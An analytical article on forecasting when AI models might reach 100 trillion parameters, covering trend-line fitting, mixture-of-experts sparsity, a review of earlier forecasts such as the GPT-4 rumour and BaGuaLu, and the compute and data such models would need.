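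Developers were slow to adopt this design for their largest models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues cited research suggesting that mixtures of experts help less as models grow, but warned that the research might have underestimated the benefits because it used a fixed amount of data. As late as July 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* pointed out that Meta's dense models outperformed existing mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3, the first in a run of record-size mixtures of experts, appeared five months later.

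High demand can make a model with many total parameters cheaper to run per token, because chips can read an expert's parameters once for many users' tokens. If Kimi K3 processes 1,000 tokens together, each expert in a layer receives about 1,000 × 16 / 896 ≈ 18 of them on average. With few users, the chips would read nearly as many parameters for far fewer tokens.

Those parameters still have to fit in memory, and newer chips made this much easier. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard equipment of 2023 and 2024, has 640 gigabytes. Kimi K3 needs 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it would need at least five such servers, and the connections between servers are slower than those within them. In a single rack of 72 GB300 chips, which exchange data at high speed, Kimi K3 would take up only about 13% of the memory. Companies began installing these racks in large numbers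 only in 2025 and 2026.

Training compute has also grown. Our World in Data's highest estimate, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, would be enough to train a compute-optimal dense model with √(9.4 × 10²⁶ / 120) ≈ 2.8 trillion parameters, if all of it went into one training run on ordinary text. More compute and better chips probably contributed more to the latest growth than sparsity did, since Kimi K3 is no sparser than Kimi K2.

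## How is a trend line fitted, and what dates does it give?

A trend line for model sizes is a straight line through the logarithms of their parameter counts. Its slope gives the doubling time *D*, which a forecaster uses to calculate when a model will reach brain scale. Because the largest models grew quickly until 2021, stalled and then grew again, the slope depends heavily on which models and years the forecaster includes. Lines drawn from each of four well-known earlier models to Kimi K3 reach 100 trillion parameters between 2030 and 2061.

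### Fitting the line

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals curves steeply upwards on an ordinary chart, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. The equation of that line is

log₁₀(*N*) = *a* + *bt*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *t* is the date in years and *b* is the slope. A slope of 1 means that models grow by one order of magnitude, or tenfold, each year. Doubling a number adds about 0.301 to its logarithm, so

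*D* = 0.301 / *b*.

A slope of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year thus means a doubling time of about one year.

Two models determine a line. With more than two, forecasters usually choose the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line, a method called least squares. When the distances are measured in logarithms, a model with twice as many parameters as the line predicts is as far from the line as a model with half as many. If forecasters instead fitted an exponential curve to the raw counts, the few largest models would determine the result, because an error of a trillion parameters for one of them would outweigh all the errors for the small models.

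One way to get a date is to extend the line until it crosses 100 trillion parameters. Another is to take only the doubling time from the line and multiply it by the number of doublings the largest existing model still needs. That model, Kimi K3, needs 5.16 doublings to reach 100 trillion and 8.48 to reach 1,000 trillion. The two methods give the same date only if the largest model lies on the line.

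### Which models to include

A forecaster can fit the line to all notable models, to those that set a size record, or to those after a date when the trend seems to have changed. The history of model sizes above lists 19 models of known size from AlexNet to MiniMax M4. Least-squares lines through different parts of that list give these results:

| Models in the fit | Number of models | Doubling time | Line reaches 100 trillion | Line reaches 1,000 trillion |
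|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 11 months | about 2031 | about 2034 |
| Record-holders | 7 | 10 months | about 2028 | about 2031 |
| From 2021 onwards | 10 | 56 months | about 2055 | about 2070 |
| From 2022 onwards | 9 | 22 months | about 2038 | about 2044 |

A line fitted to all notable models describes a typical important model, but the date of the first brain-scale model depends on the largest ones. A line fitted only to models that set a size record suits the question better, but it uses very few models, so one unusual model can distort it. For example, Shazeer and colleagues' 137-billion-parameter model from 2017 keeps GPT-1, BERT-Large and GPT-2 off the list of records, although those three show how quickly language models grew.

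The record-holders' line also passes through about 30 trillion parameters in July 2026, more than ten times the size of Kimi K3. Starting from Kimi K3 and using only the line's slope gives a date of late 2030 instead of 2028.

Fitting separate lines before and after a break avoids averaging fast and slow periods together, but the forecaster has to decide where the break is. The fits starting in 2021 and in 2022 differ by one model, the Switch Transformer, yet their dates for 100 trillion parameters are 17 years apart. The Switch Transformer was unusually large for its time, and a model at the start of a short period strongly affects the slope.

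The trend in training compute depends much less on which models are included. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* describes separate fits to notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. In all four, compute had recently grown four- to fivefold a year.

### Villalobos and colleagues' study of 238 models

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed published analysis of parameter trends. It uses the parameter counts of 238 models from the 1950s to 2022. Each model had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, improved on the best result in a relevant test, or was used somewhere important, such as in a major search engine. The dataset generally includes only the largest model from each paper. About 80% of the models were from after 2010, so the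 data provide little evidence about earlier decades.

Growth accelerated sharply around the middle of 2018, and the researchers fitted separate lines before and after that point. They also split the later models by size (a higher R² means a closer fit):

| Period and models | Number of models | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018, all | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months | 0.62 |
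| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, smaller group | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, larger group | 27 | 0 | no clear trend | 0.00 |

Villalobos and colleagues thought that two groups of models might describe the period better than a single line. Models in the smaller group had up to about 20 billion parameters, and those in the larger group had at least 70 billion. On this view, ordinary models were growing faster than before, while very large models appeared in 2020 and then stopped growing. The single line is so steep partly because it connects the small models of 2018 with the very large ones of 2020 to 2022. However, the researchers warned that splitting so few models by both date and size risked overfitting.

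A forecast made in July 2022 would have depended heavily on which of these descriptions it used. Doubling the Switch Transformer's 1.6 trillion parameters every 4.2 months gives 100 trillion in about August 2024. The smaller group's line, which starts from 20 billion and doubles every eight months, reaches 100 trillion in about September 2030. The larger group's line gives no date, because its slope could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a range that runs from models shrinking by 60% a year to growing by about 60%.

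### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Very few models in the dataset had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, a scarcity the researchers called the "parameter gap". To see whether it could be due to chance, they fitted one exponential trend with random scatter to all 238 models. They used that trend to generate 10,000 artificial datasets with the same dates, and in each they measured the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models. The chance of a gap as wide as the real one was about 1 in 100,000.

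The chance was 2% for language models alone, which is much weaker evidence. The simulation also assumed steady growth, although the researchers had found that growth accelerated sharply in 2018. A very low probability may therefore be partly due to a wrong assumption about the trend, and not only to developers avoiding models of this size.

The gap was also not completely empty. Anthropic had a 52-billion-parameter model that did not meet the criteria for inclusion, and Google had trained a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM that the dataset omitted because the full version was larger. Villalobos and colleagues still found it surprising that so few projects had chosen such a size for their largest model, and considered five explanations:

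- **Special computers.** Derek Jones, who first noticed the gap, suggested that above about 50 billion parameters it became cheaper to use purpose-built supercomputers than ordinary cloud hardware. But developers had trained most models on both sides of the gap with chips that anyone could rent.
- **The difficulty of training across several servers.** A server with 8 or 16 GPUs could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Anything larger needed several servers, with slower connections between them and considerable engineering work. Once a team had paid that fixed cost, it had little reason to stop at 30 or 40 billion. The researchers were confident that this threshold existed, but developers they contacted did not describe it as a major factor.
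- **The difficulty of running the model.** One GPU could run a model with 20 billion parameters but not one with 40 billion. The research group EleutherAI gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. Meta, however, built its 175-billion-parameter OPT model partly to widen access to large models, even though running it took 16 GPUs.
- **Unequal resources.** Large companies could afford much bigger models than universities could. This does not explain why the large companies also built models below the gap but almost none inside it.
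- **Competition with GPT-3.** GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier dense language model, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Developers who wanted to beat it built models of similar size or larger, while the others worked on specialised tasks or new methods with much smaller models.

The researchers considered competition with GPT-3 the best-supported explanation, because most of the large models had set records in generating English or Chinese text and most of the small ones had not attempted to. One weakness of this explanation is that Word2Vec, a system for representing words as lists of numbers, was also about ten times as large as earlier language models, yet no gap followed its release. The researchers also could not rule out that the difficulty of training or running models across several chips contributed to the gap.

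They expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and it did. Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, has 47 billion parameters. They also predicted that the overall trend would catch up with the very large models, since those showed no sign of growing. That prediction was a better guide to the next few years than their 4.2-month doubling time.

### More recent growth rates

Epoch AI has kept expanding its database since that study. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) used it to estimate that parameter counts had roughly doubled every year since 2010. Starting from Kimi K3, parameter counts growing at that rate would reach 100 trillion in about September 2031 and 1,000 trillion in about January 2035.

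The average covers very different periods, including the rapid growth of 2018 to 2021 and the pause that followed. When Our World in Data published the estimate in January 2025, the largest model in the database was QMoE, with 1.6 trillion parameters. QMoE is a compressed version of the Switch Transformer, so the record size had not changed in four years, even though the long-run average was still a doubling every year.

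Omdia estimated growth of 5% a year since 2021, a figure Cyprus Mail reported three months before Kimi K3's release. At that rate, parameter counts double every 14 years, and growing from Kimi K3's size to 100 trillion parameters would take about 73 years. Both averages could be right, because they cover different years, and Omdia's covers almost exactly the pause.

### Dates from Kimi K3

The effect of the starting year is easiest to see with only two models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in May 2020, and Kimi K3 had 16 times as many in July 2026, 74 months later. Sixteenfold growth is four doublings, so

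*D* = 74 / 4 = 18.5 months

wait for 100 trillion = 18.5 × 5.16 ≈ 95 months,

which gives June 2034. The following table repeats the calculation with other earlier models and keeps Kimi K3 as the later one:

| Earlier model | Growth up to Kimi K3 | Doubling time | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 2.8-fold in 1 year | 8 months | early 2030 | spring 2032 |
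| AlexNet, September 2012 | 47,000-fold in 13.8 years | 11 months | early 2031 | early 2034 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 16-fold in 6.2 years | 18.5 months | mid-2034 | mid-2039 |
| Switch Transformer, January 2021 | 1.75-fold in 5.5 years | 82 months | about 2061 | about 2084 |

The dates for 100 trillion parameters differ by up to 31 years, and those for 1,000 trillion by up to 52. The choice of earlier model affects the date more than uncertainty about the number of synapses in the brain does, except at the slowest growth rate. Raising the target tenfold adds about two years at Kimi K2's rate and five at GPT-3's, but 23 at the Switch Transformer's.

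Kimi K3 may also be the wrong model to end with, since closed models could be larger. If one of them had 10 trillion parameters, the hardware-based guess for Claude Mythos 5, in July 2026, growth from GPT-3 would be 57-fold, or 5.84 doublings, and the doubling time would fall to 12.7 months. Reaching 100 trillion would then take 3.32 more doublings, which moves the date from mid-2034 to January 2030. The date for 1,000 trillion would move from 2039 to July 2033.

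Of the 53 months that the larger endpoint takes off the forecast, about 34 come from starting closer to the target and the other 19 come from the steeper slope. An error in the size of the latest model therefore affects the date through both the starting point and the slope.

### Choice of endpoints

If the models at the two ends have *N*₁ and *N*₂ parameters and appeared *T* years apart, and the target is *B* parameters, the whole calculation reduces to

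wait = *T* × log₂(*B* / *N*₂) / log₂(*N*₂ / *N*₁).

When the two models are similar in size, the logarithm in the denominator is small, and small changes to it change the forecast date a lot. If the Switch Transformer had 1.4 trillion parameters instead of 1.6 trillion, the forecast would be late 2054 instead of 2061. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* gives a more exact count of 1.04 trillion for Kimi K2, but using it moves the date by less than two months.

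Choosing two models that are very different in size, such as AlexNet and Kimi K3, makes the result more stable, but most of the growth between them took place before 2021, under conditions that may not return. Two models close together in time, such as Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, reflect current conditions, but the growth between them could just be an unusually large jump by one company.

Fits over long periods have the same problem, because they can combine different growth rates. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which describes a 2021 forerunner of the dataset, estimated by eye that model sizes doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until sometime between 2016 and 2018. Villalobos and colleagues' line for the period before 2018 has a doubling time of 39 months. Their line starts in 1952, so the slower growth of earlier decades affects its slope.

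### Selection of notable models

The 2021 dataset had 139 systems. Its compilers said they favoured academic papers, papers in English and systems they found interesting or impressive. They also tended to include papers that stated the parameter count, especially those about models built to test how large a model could be. A sample with too many such models from recent years would exaggerate growth.

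The criteria for notability have also changed since the 2022 study. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* now includes models that had more than a million monthly users or cost more than a million dollars to train. Expensive models are often large, so a line fitted to today's notable models describes a slightly different population.

Excluding a whole type of system can matter more. The largest model in the 2021 dataset was a Facebook recommender system, which predicts what a user will want to see or buy. It had 12 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as Kimi K3. If recommender systems count, the record did not grow between 2021 and Kimi K3's release, and the method gives no date. Leaving them out is reasonable for a forecast about language models, but the forecaster has to decide to do so before fitting the line.

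Missing data can also distort the trend line, because companies choose which parameter counts to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by a Stanford University institute, found that reported parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion while disclosure declined. A flat trend line could therefore mean either that the largest models stopped growing or that companies stopped reporting their sizes.

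### Mixing dense and sparse models

A line from GPT-3 to Kimi K3 connects a dense model with a sparse one. Kimi K3 has fewer active parameters than GPT-3, so a line fitted to active parameters slopes downward and never reaches 100 trillion. A line through dense models alone has no record-setting model to include after PaLM in April 2022, at least among models of known size.

Villalobos and colleagues had the same difficulty. The language models in their larger group appeared to be getting smaller over time until the researchers removed two early mixtures of experts, GShard and the Switch Transformer. They also excluded one version of Word2Vec as an outlier. It had about 10 billion parameters in 2014, far more than other models of the time, because it stored a table with a separate list of numbers for every word in a huge vocabulary. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Parameter count of ML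 systems through time* pointed out that only a handful of the parameters in such a table are used for a given input.

Using total parameters throughout is consistent with counting all the brain's synapses, but part of the growth in that total since GPT-3 came from the switch from dense to sparse models. Developers can repeat that gain only by making models much sparser than Kimi K3, so past growth may overstate how fast the total can grow in future.

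### Breaks in the trend

The confidence interval of a least-squares fit understates how far wrong the forecast could be, because it doesn't account for the choice of which models to include. For the 19 models from AlexNet to MiniMax M4, R² is 0.73 and the 95% interval for the doubling time is 8 to 15 months. Starting from Kimi K3, that interval gives dates from about the beginning of 2030 to early 2033 for 100 trillion parameters. A line fitted only to the models since 2021 reaches that size in about 2055, and one fitted only to the models since 2022 reaches it in about 2038, both far outside that range.

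The interval is narrow because the calculation assumes that one straight line describes the whole period and that models scatter around it independently. The interval covers uncertainty about the slope of that line, but not the possibility that growth will speed up or slow down. The models are also not independent, because developers of competing models chose sizes partly in response to GPT-3, and several models in the list come from the same companies.

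The 2022 study shows how large this error can be. It estimated that model size doubled every 3.5 to 4.3 months from 2018 to 2022. Even at the slower rate, a model the size of the Switch Transformer in July 2022 would have been followed by one with about 3,700 trillion parameters by July 2026, about 1,300 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

Adding more models from the same period would have narrowed that range without improving the forecast. The growth rate of the largest models changed in 2018, after 2021 and again around 2025, or every three to four years. If sizes double once a year, growing from Kimi K3's size to 100 trillion parameters would take more than five years, longer than either interval between those changes.

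## What did earlier forecasts of brain-scale models say, and what happened?

Forecasters have predicted brain-scale networks since at least 2016, and several of their deadlines have passed. Whether the forecasts were right depends on what counts as a model with 100 trillion parameters. Engineers have tested training systems at that scale since 2021, but nobody has released a language model close to that size.

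### The 2016 textbook chart

*Deep Learning* (2016), a textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, charted the number of neurons in 20 artificial networks, from the perceptron of the late 1950s to GoogLeNet in 2014. It estimated that networks had doubled in size about every 2.4 years and extended that trend to the human brain. It predicted that networks would not have as many neurons as the brain until at least the 2050s, unless new technology allowed faster growth.

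The 40 years from 2016 to the mid-2050s allow about 17 doublings, a factor of roughly 100,000. To end at 86 billion neurons, the line has to pass through about 0.8 million in 2016, 2.5 million in 2020 and 14 million in 2026. GPT-3 was fairly close to it in 2020, since it had 96 layers with 49,152 neurons each, or 4.7 million. Kimi K3 is well above it. Its routed experts contain

3,072 neurons × 896 experts × 92 layers ≈ 253 million neurons.

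Kimi K3 would need about 340 times as many neurons to match the brain. Even at the textbook's growth rate, models would reach that number in about 2046, so the forecast now looks too late. But this depends on which neurons are counted. Only about 5 million of Kimi K3's neurons are active for any one token, and counting only those would put it below the textbook's trend line.

### Forecasts from 2020 and 2021

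In February 2020, shortly before GPT-3, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* The largest dense language model at the time was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters. For the answer to be yes, the largest parameter count would have to grow about 5,900-fold from Turing-NLG's in under six years, doubling every 5.6 months. Starting from Shazeer and colleagues' 137-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it would have to double every 7.4 months.

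The question resolved as "Yes" on 28 March 2022, nearly four years early, when the 203 forecasters put the chance at 90%. The likely reason was BaGuaLu, a Chinese training system presented at a conference the following week. Its developers reported that it could train a model with 174 trillion parameters.

A year after Barnett posed the question, David Shapiro, who writes about AI as daveshap, made a forecast from the sizes of recent language models. GPT-2's final version had 1.5 billion parameters in November 2019, and the Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion in January 2021. Shapiro described this as roughly tenfold growth every three months, and doubted that it would continue. At that rate, models would reach 1,600 trillion parameters by the end of 2021. By these dates, growth was slower than he described. Parameter counts rose about 1,070-fold in 14 months, or tenfold every 4.6 months,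 and the last step, from GPT-3 to the Switch Transformer, was ninefold in eight months.

Shapiro then calculated two slower paths from 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021:

| Year | Doubling every year | Quadrupling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.8 trillion | 102 trillion |
| 2026 | 51 trillion | 1,638 trillion |
| 2027 | 102 trillion | 6,554 trillion |
| 2030 | 819 trillion | 419,430 trillion |

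Shapiro's target was 700 trillion synapses, an overestimate that comes from applying the neocortex's ratio of synapses to neurons to the whole brain. On the slower projected path, models would pass that number by 2030. Shapiro expected Microsoft, IBM and Google to be able to run human-scale networks by then, ordinary companies by 2040, and laptop owners by 2050.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about one eighteenth of the number projected for 2026 on the slower path and less than one five-hundredth of the number on the faster path. Shapiro correctly predicted that growth would slow once the novelty of recent breakthroughs wore off, but it slowed far more than on either path.

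### The rumour about GPT-4

The best-known forecast of a 100-trillion-parameter model came from Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras. In August 2021 he told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. He attributed this to conversations with OpenAI rather than extrapolating from a trend. Cerebras had just announced hardware for models of about that size, so it had a commercial interest in the idea that customers would soon need it.

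The number was extreme even given how quickly GPT models had been growing. GPT-2 had 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1, and GPT-3 had 117 times as many as GPT-2. Another 117-fold increase would have given GPT-4 about 20 trillion parameters.

In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, the writer who did the most to spread the claim describes how it spread. In September 2021, this writer published an article that stated the 100 trillion figure as fact in its headline and changed Feldman's "several years" to "a few years". The article got about 100,000 views. People on social media later shared pictures of a small circle for GPT-3 beside an enormous one for GPT-4, and two of these pictures together got about 5 million views.

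OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had denied the claim almost immediately in an online question-and-answer session. According to The Decoder, he said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute, and that progress would come mainly from better data, algorithms and fine-tuning. Altman had asked the audience not to repeat what he said, and The Algorithmic Bridge did not publish a correction until April 2022. The pictures became most popular later, after the release of ChatGPT drew a much larger audience to the subject.

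When an interviewer asked Altman about the number again in January 2023, he called it "complete bullshit", Futurism reported. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the picture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size. If the widely reported figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, the rumoured number was about 56 times too high.

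In August 2026, 钛媒体 (TMTPost) repeated a similar rumour that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI has not published GPT-6's size either.

### Cerebras's 120 trillion parameters

Cerebras sells a machine called the CS-2, which contains a chip the size of a dinner plate made from a whole silicon wafer. On 24 August 2021 the company announced a single system for models with more than 120 trillion parameters, according to Future Timeline's *World's first brain-scale AI solution* (2021). Feldman told VentureBeat (2021) that the company could also connect 192 of the machines.

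The figure of 120 trillion was the maximum number of weights that one separate memory unit could store, according to Tom's Hardware. The unit would send the weights to the chip one layer at a time. Cerebras had not trained a model of that size. By June 2022 the language models that the company and its customers had trained on the CS-2 had between 1.3 billion and about 20 billion parameters, and Feldman was still describing what the machine could do, telling AIwire (2022), "We could do 100 trillion."

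According to TechPowerUp, Cerebras advertised the CS-2's successor, the CS-3, for models of up to 24 trillion parameters, a fifth of the earlier figure. The CS-3 can have 1.2 petabytes of external memory. Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter, so that would be enough for 75 trillion parameters. The newer claim therefore leaves a margin that the earlier one probably did not.

### Recommendation systems with lookup tables

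Recommendation systems, such as Facebook's 12-trillion-parameter model, can be very large because they store a list of numbers for each user, video or product in a lookup table. The system retrieves the relevant rows and passes them to an ordinary neural network, which makes the prediction.

Tables can also have rows for combinations of items. A service with a million users and a million videos needs two million rows to describe them separately, but a trillion to describe every user-video pair. With 100 numbers in each row, the table of pairs would have 100 trillion parameters. Finding a row takes about as much computation in a huge table as in a small one.

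*Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) described a system for training recommendation models at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. It noted that the embedding table can hold more than 99.99% of such a model's parameters. In a model with 100 trillion parameters, the neural network would have fewer than 10 billion, less than a tenth of Kimi K3's active parameters.

Lian and colleagues ran scalability experiments on recommendation models with up to 100 trillion parameters, using Google's cloud computers. They did train the models, but experiments of this kind test whether the system works at that size and how fast it runs. The researchers reported that each increase in the size of recommendation models had brought much better recommendations, so the additional parameters can be useful. A 100-trillion-parameter model of this type could still only predict users' behaviour.

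### M6-10T

Alibaba's M6-10T had only a tenth of the parameters needed for brain scale, but its developers described its training in more detail than those of the larger systems did. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, built a mixture of experts with 48 layers and 10,240 experts per layer. Each expert had two grids of 1,024 × 9,984 weights, so the total was

48 × 10,240 × 2 × 1,024 × 9,984 ≈ 10 trillion parameters.

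They trained it on text and images for about 10 days, using 512 Nvidia V100 GPUs. The parameters alone needed 20 terabytes at two bytes each, but the GPUs had at most 16 terabytes of memory in total. The researchers therefore kept some parameters in the servers' ordinary memory and copied them to the GPUs when needed. This copying was so slow that a training step took about 180 seconds.

To save time, they began with a version in which all 48 layers shared one set of weights. This version had only about 200 billion parameters and took 14 seconds per step. They later gave each layer its own copy of the weights and let the copies change independently. If *x* is the number of steps with shared weights and *y* the number with all 10 trillion parameters, then the totals of 15,000 steps and 10 days (864,000 seconds) give

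*x* + *y* = 15,000
14*x* + 180*y* = 864,000,

so *y* is about 3,900. Roughly three quarters of the training steps thus adjusted a model one forty-eighth of the advertised size.

With 8 examples per GPU, the 3,900 training steps at full size covered about 16 million examples. Even if each example had 512 tokens, as in the researchers' smaller experiments, the total would be about 8 billion tokens. Kimi K2, with a tenth as many parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 times as many.

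After the same number of training examples, M6-10T predicted its training data better than an earlier Alibaba model with 1 trillion parameters. Lin and colleagues left open whether this would make it better at practical tasks. They had tested the method on such tasks only with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which was slightly worse at summarising news than a 350-million-parameter model. 钛媒体 judged that M6 was less capable than one would expect of a model with 10 trillion parameters, and that today's small open models outperform it.

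### BaGuaLu

Researchers at Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions wrote BaGuaLu, a system for training models on a new Sunway supercomputer with more than 37 million processor cores. Their 2022 paper reported that it trained models with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. The system could train models with up to 174 trillion parameters, but no finished model of that size followed.

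Other writers soon treated the limit as a record that had already been set. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), a survey of training methods, listed BaGuaLu with 174 trillion parameters beside the Switch Transformer in a table of released models, and noted that this rivalled the number of synapses in a human brain.

The same group's next system, *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used 12,288 GPUs to train a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. That is less than a hundredth of the earlier figure and much closer to ordinary practice, about the size of Kimi K2. The group wanted to make training faster and stop it from crashing.

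### Storing, running and training a model

An untrained model's parameters can be random numbers, and storing 100 trillion of them takes 200 terabytes at two bytes each. Users of the prediction market Manifold discussed whether such a model would count under the question *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*, which had a deadline at the end of 2025. One argued that a model exists as soon as its parameters have starting values. Another asked about combining 1,400 copies of Meta's Llama 2, each with 70 billion parameters, into a mixture of experts and training the result briefly. That would make 98 trillion parameters, almost all of them duplicates.

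Running some training steps is harder because the memory needed rises to 1.6 petabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter, and thousands of chips have to exchange data fast enough that they don't sit idle. A few steps are enough to show that the hardware and software work and to measure their speed, but they barely change the parameters, so the model learns almost nothing.

Training a useful model takes enough time and data for the parameters to store something of value, and thousands of chips must keep running for weeks or months. Zhai and colleagues measured one cause of failure in a 423-billion-parameter mixture of experts on 512 GPUs. In 2.9% of steps, the router sent so many tokens to the same experts that a GPU could run out of memory. Restarting took 284 seconds, or 16 times as long as a normal step.

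With memory set for an average step, training ran at 30% of the chips' maximum speed between crashes. Restarts added 0.029 × 16 ≈ 46% to the running time, cutting the effective speed to about 20%. A more cautious setting avoided the crashes and ran at 24.6%. A demonstration of a few dozen steps might not have crashed, and the first setting would then have looked faster.

### Scoring the forecasts

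The table compares each forecast with the kind of model it was about. It also includes TIME's 2023 forecast and two further Metaculus questions.

| Forecast | Prediction | Kind of model | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016 | As many neurons as the brain in the 2050s at the earliest | Working networks | Not yet due, growth faster than predicted |
| Barnett's question, 2020 | 90% chance of 100 trillion parameters before 2026 | Any trained model | Resolved "Yes" in 2022 |
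| Shapiro's slower path, 2021 | 51 trillion in 2026 | Useful language models | 18 times too high |
| Shapiro's faster path, 2021 | 102 trillion in 2024 | Useful language models | Wrong |
| Feldman on GPT-4, 2021 | About 100 trillion | A commercial language model | Wrong, probably by a factor of about 56 |
| Cerebras, 2021 | Hardware for 120 trillion | Storage capacity | No known model of that size |
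| TIME, 2023 | 100 trillion by 2028 | Useful AI systems | Not yet due, 36 times Kimi K3's size |
| Dense-model question, 2023 | 28% chance of 100 trillion before 2026 | Any trained dense model | No known model of that size |
| Largest model before 2030 | Median of about 1,000 trillion | Any trained model | Not yet due |

The Metaculus question *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) opened ten months after Barnett's resolved. Requiring a dense model excludes mixtures of experts and lookup tables, the two designs that had made such large totals possible. Forecasters put the probability at 28% in one early snapshot and 15% later. PaLM is still the largest dense model of known size, and it would have to be 185 times as large to qualify.

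Whether a forecast was too low or too high can depend on which model it is compared with. On Shapiro's slower path, models would have 3.2 trillion parameters in 2022. That was about 54 times too low compared with BaGuaLu's 174 trillion, but the forecast was 18 times too high compared with the largest open language model of 2026.

The forecast for 2030 has the same ambiguity. In Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained*, the median was about 2,080 trillion parameters at one point and 1,010 trillion in a later listing beside Barnett's question. Reaching 1,010 trillion requires less than a sixfold increase if BaGuaLu counts as the current record, and another supercomputer demonstration could achieve that. If only useful language models count, the record has to grow 360-fold from Kimi K3, doubling about every five months until the end of 2029.

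## When could chips, compute and data support a model of 100 trillion parameters?

By about 2028, the largest AI companies could have enough compute to train a mixture-of-experts model with 100 trillion parameters. A compute-optimal dense model of that size would need about 150 times as much training compute, so training one would become possible in the 2030s. Both models would also need more training text than anyone is known to have used, and enough fast memory to run them.

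### Compute and text

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a dense model with 10¹⁴ parameters needs

tokens = 20 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵

compute = 6 × 10¹⁴ × (2 × 10¹⁵) = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

A mixture of experts with a sparsity of 30 would use only 3.3 trillion of its 100 trillion parameters per token. Sparse models need more training tokens per active parameter than dense ones, and experiments from 2025 suggest about six times as many at this sparsity. Assuming 6 × 20 = 120 tokens per active parameter,

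tokens = 120 × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴

compute = 6 × (3.3 × 10¹²) × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

If the best ratio is 240 instead of 120, both results double.

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Our World in Data's newer estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Extending that growth from GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026 gives these dates:

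| Model | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra | Date at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion parameters, sparsity 30 | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8.5 | early 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion parameters, sparsity 30 | 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 850 | end of 2030 |
| 100 trillion parameters, dense | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1,300 | early 2031 |
| 1,000 trillion parameters, dense | 1.2 × 10³² FLOP | 130,000 | early 2034 |

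Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the site could train the sparse 100-trillion-parameter model in about five and a half months, but the dense one would take 68 years.

Growth in training compute may slow before these dates. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects the leading developers to reach a limit of about nine months per run by around 2027, because even longer runs make little economic sense. Without the contribution from lengthening runs, fivefold growth would fall to 5^(2/3) ≈ 2.9-fold. If the slowdown began immediately, the sparse model's date would move to late 2028 and the dense model's to mid-2033.

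Text is scarcer than compute. The sparse model would need 400 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as Alibaba used to train Qwen3-8B. DCLM-Pool, a research collection of raw web pages, has about 240 trillion tokens, and developers would discard much of it as too poor to train on. The dense model would need more than eight times as many tokens as the whole collection contains. Developers would therefore have to find other kinds of data, generate text with existing models or train on the same text repeatedly.

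### Memory for training

Training a model takes more memory than running it, but much of that memory can be slow. In *Scaling Infrastructure to Support Multi-Trillion Parameter LLM Training* (2023), Isaev, McDonald and Vuduc estimated how fast 4,096 GPUs could train models of up to 128 trillion parameters. At 20 bytes per parameter, the largest model would need about 2.6 petabytes of memory. They found that 120 gibibytes of fast memory and 2 tebibytes of slower memory per GPU would be enough to keep the GPUs above 75% of their maximum speed.

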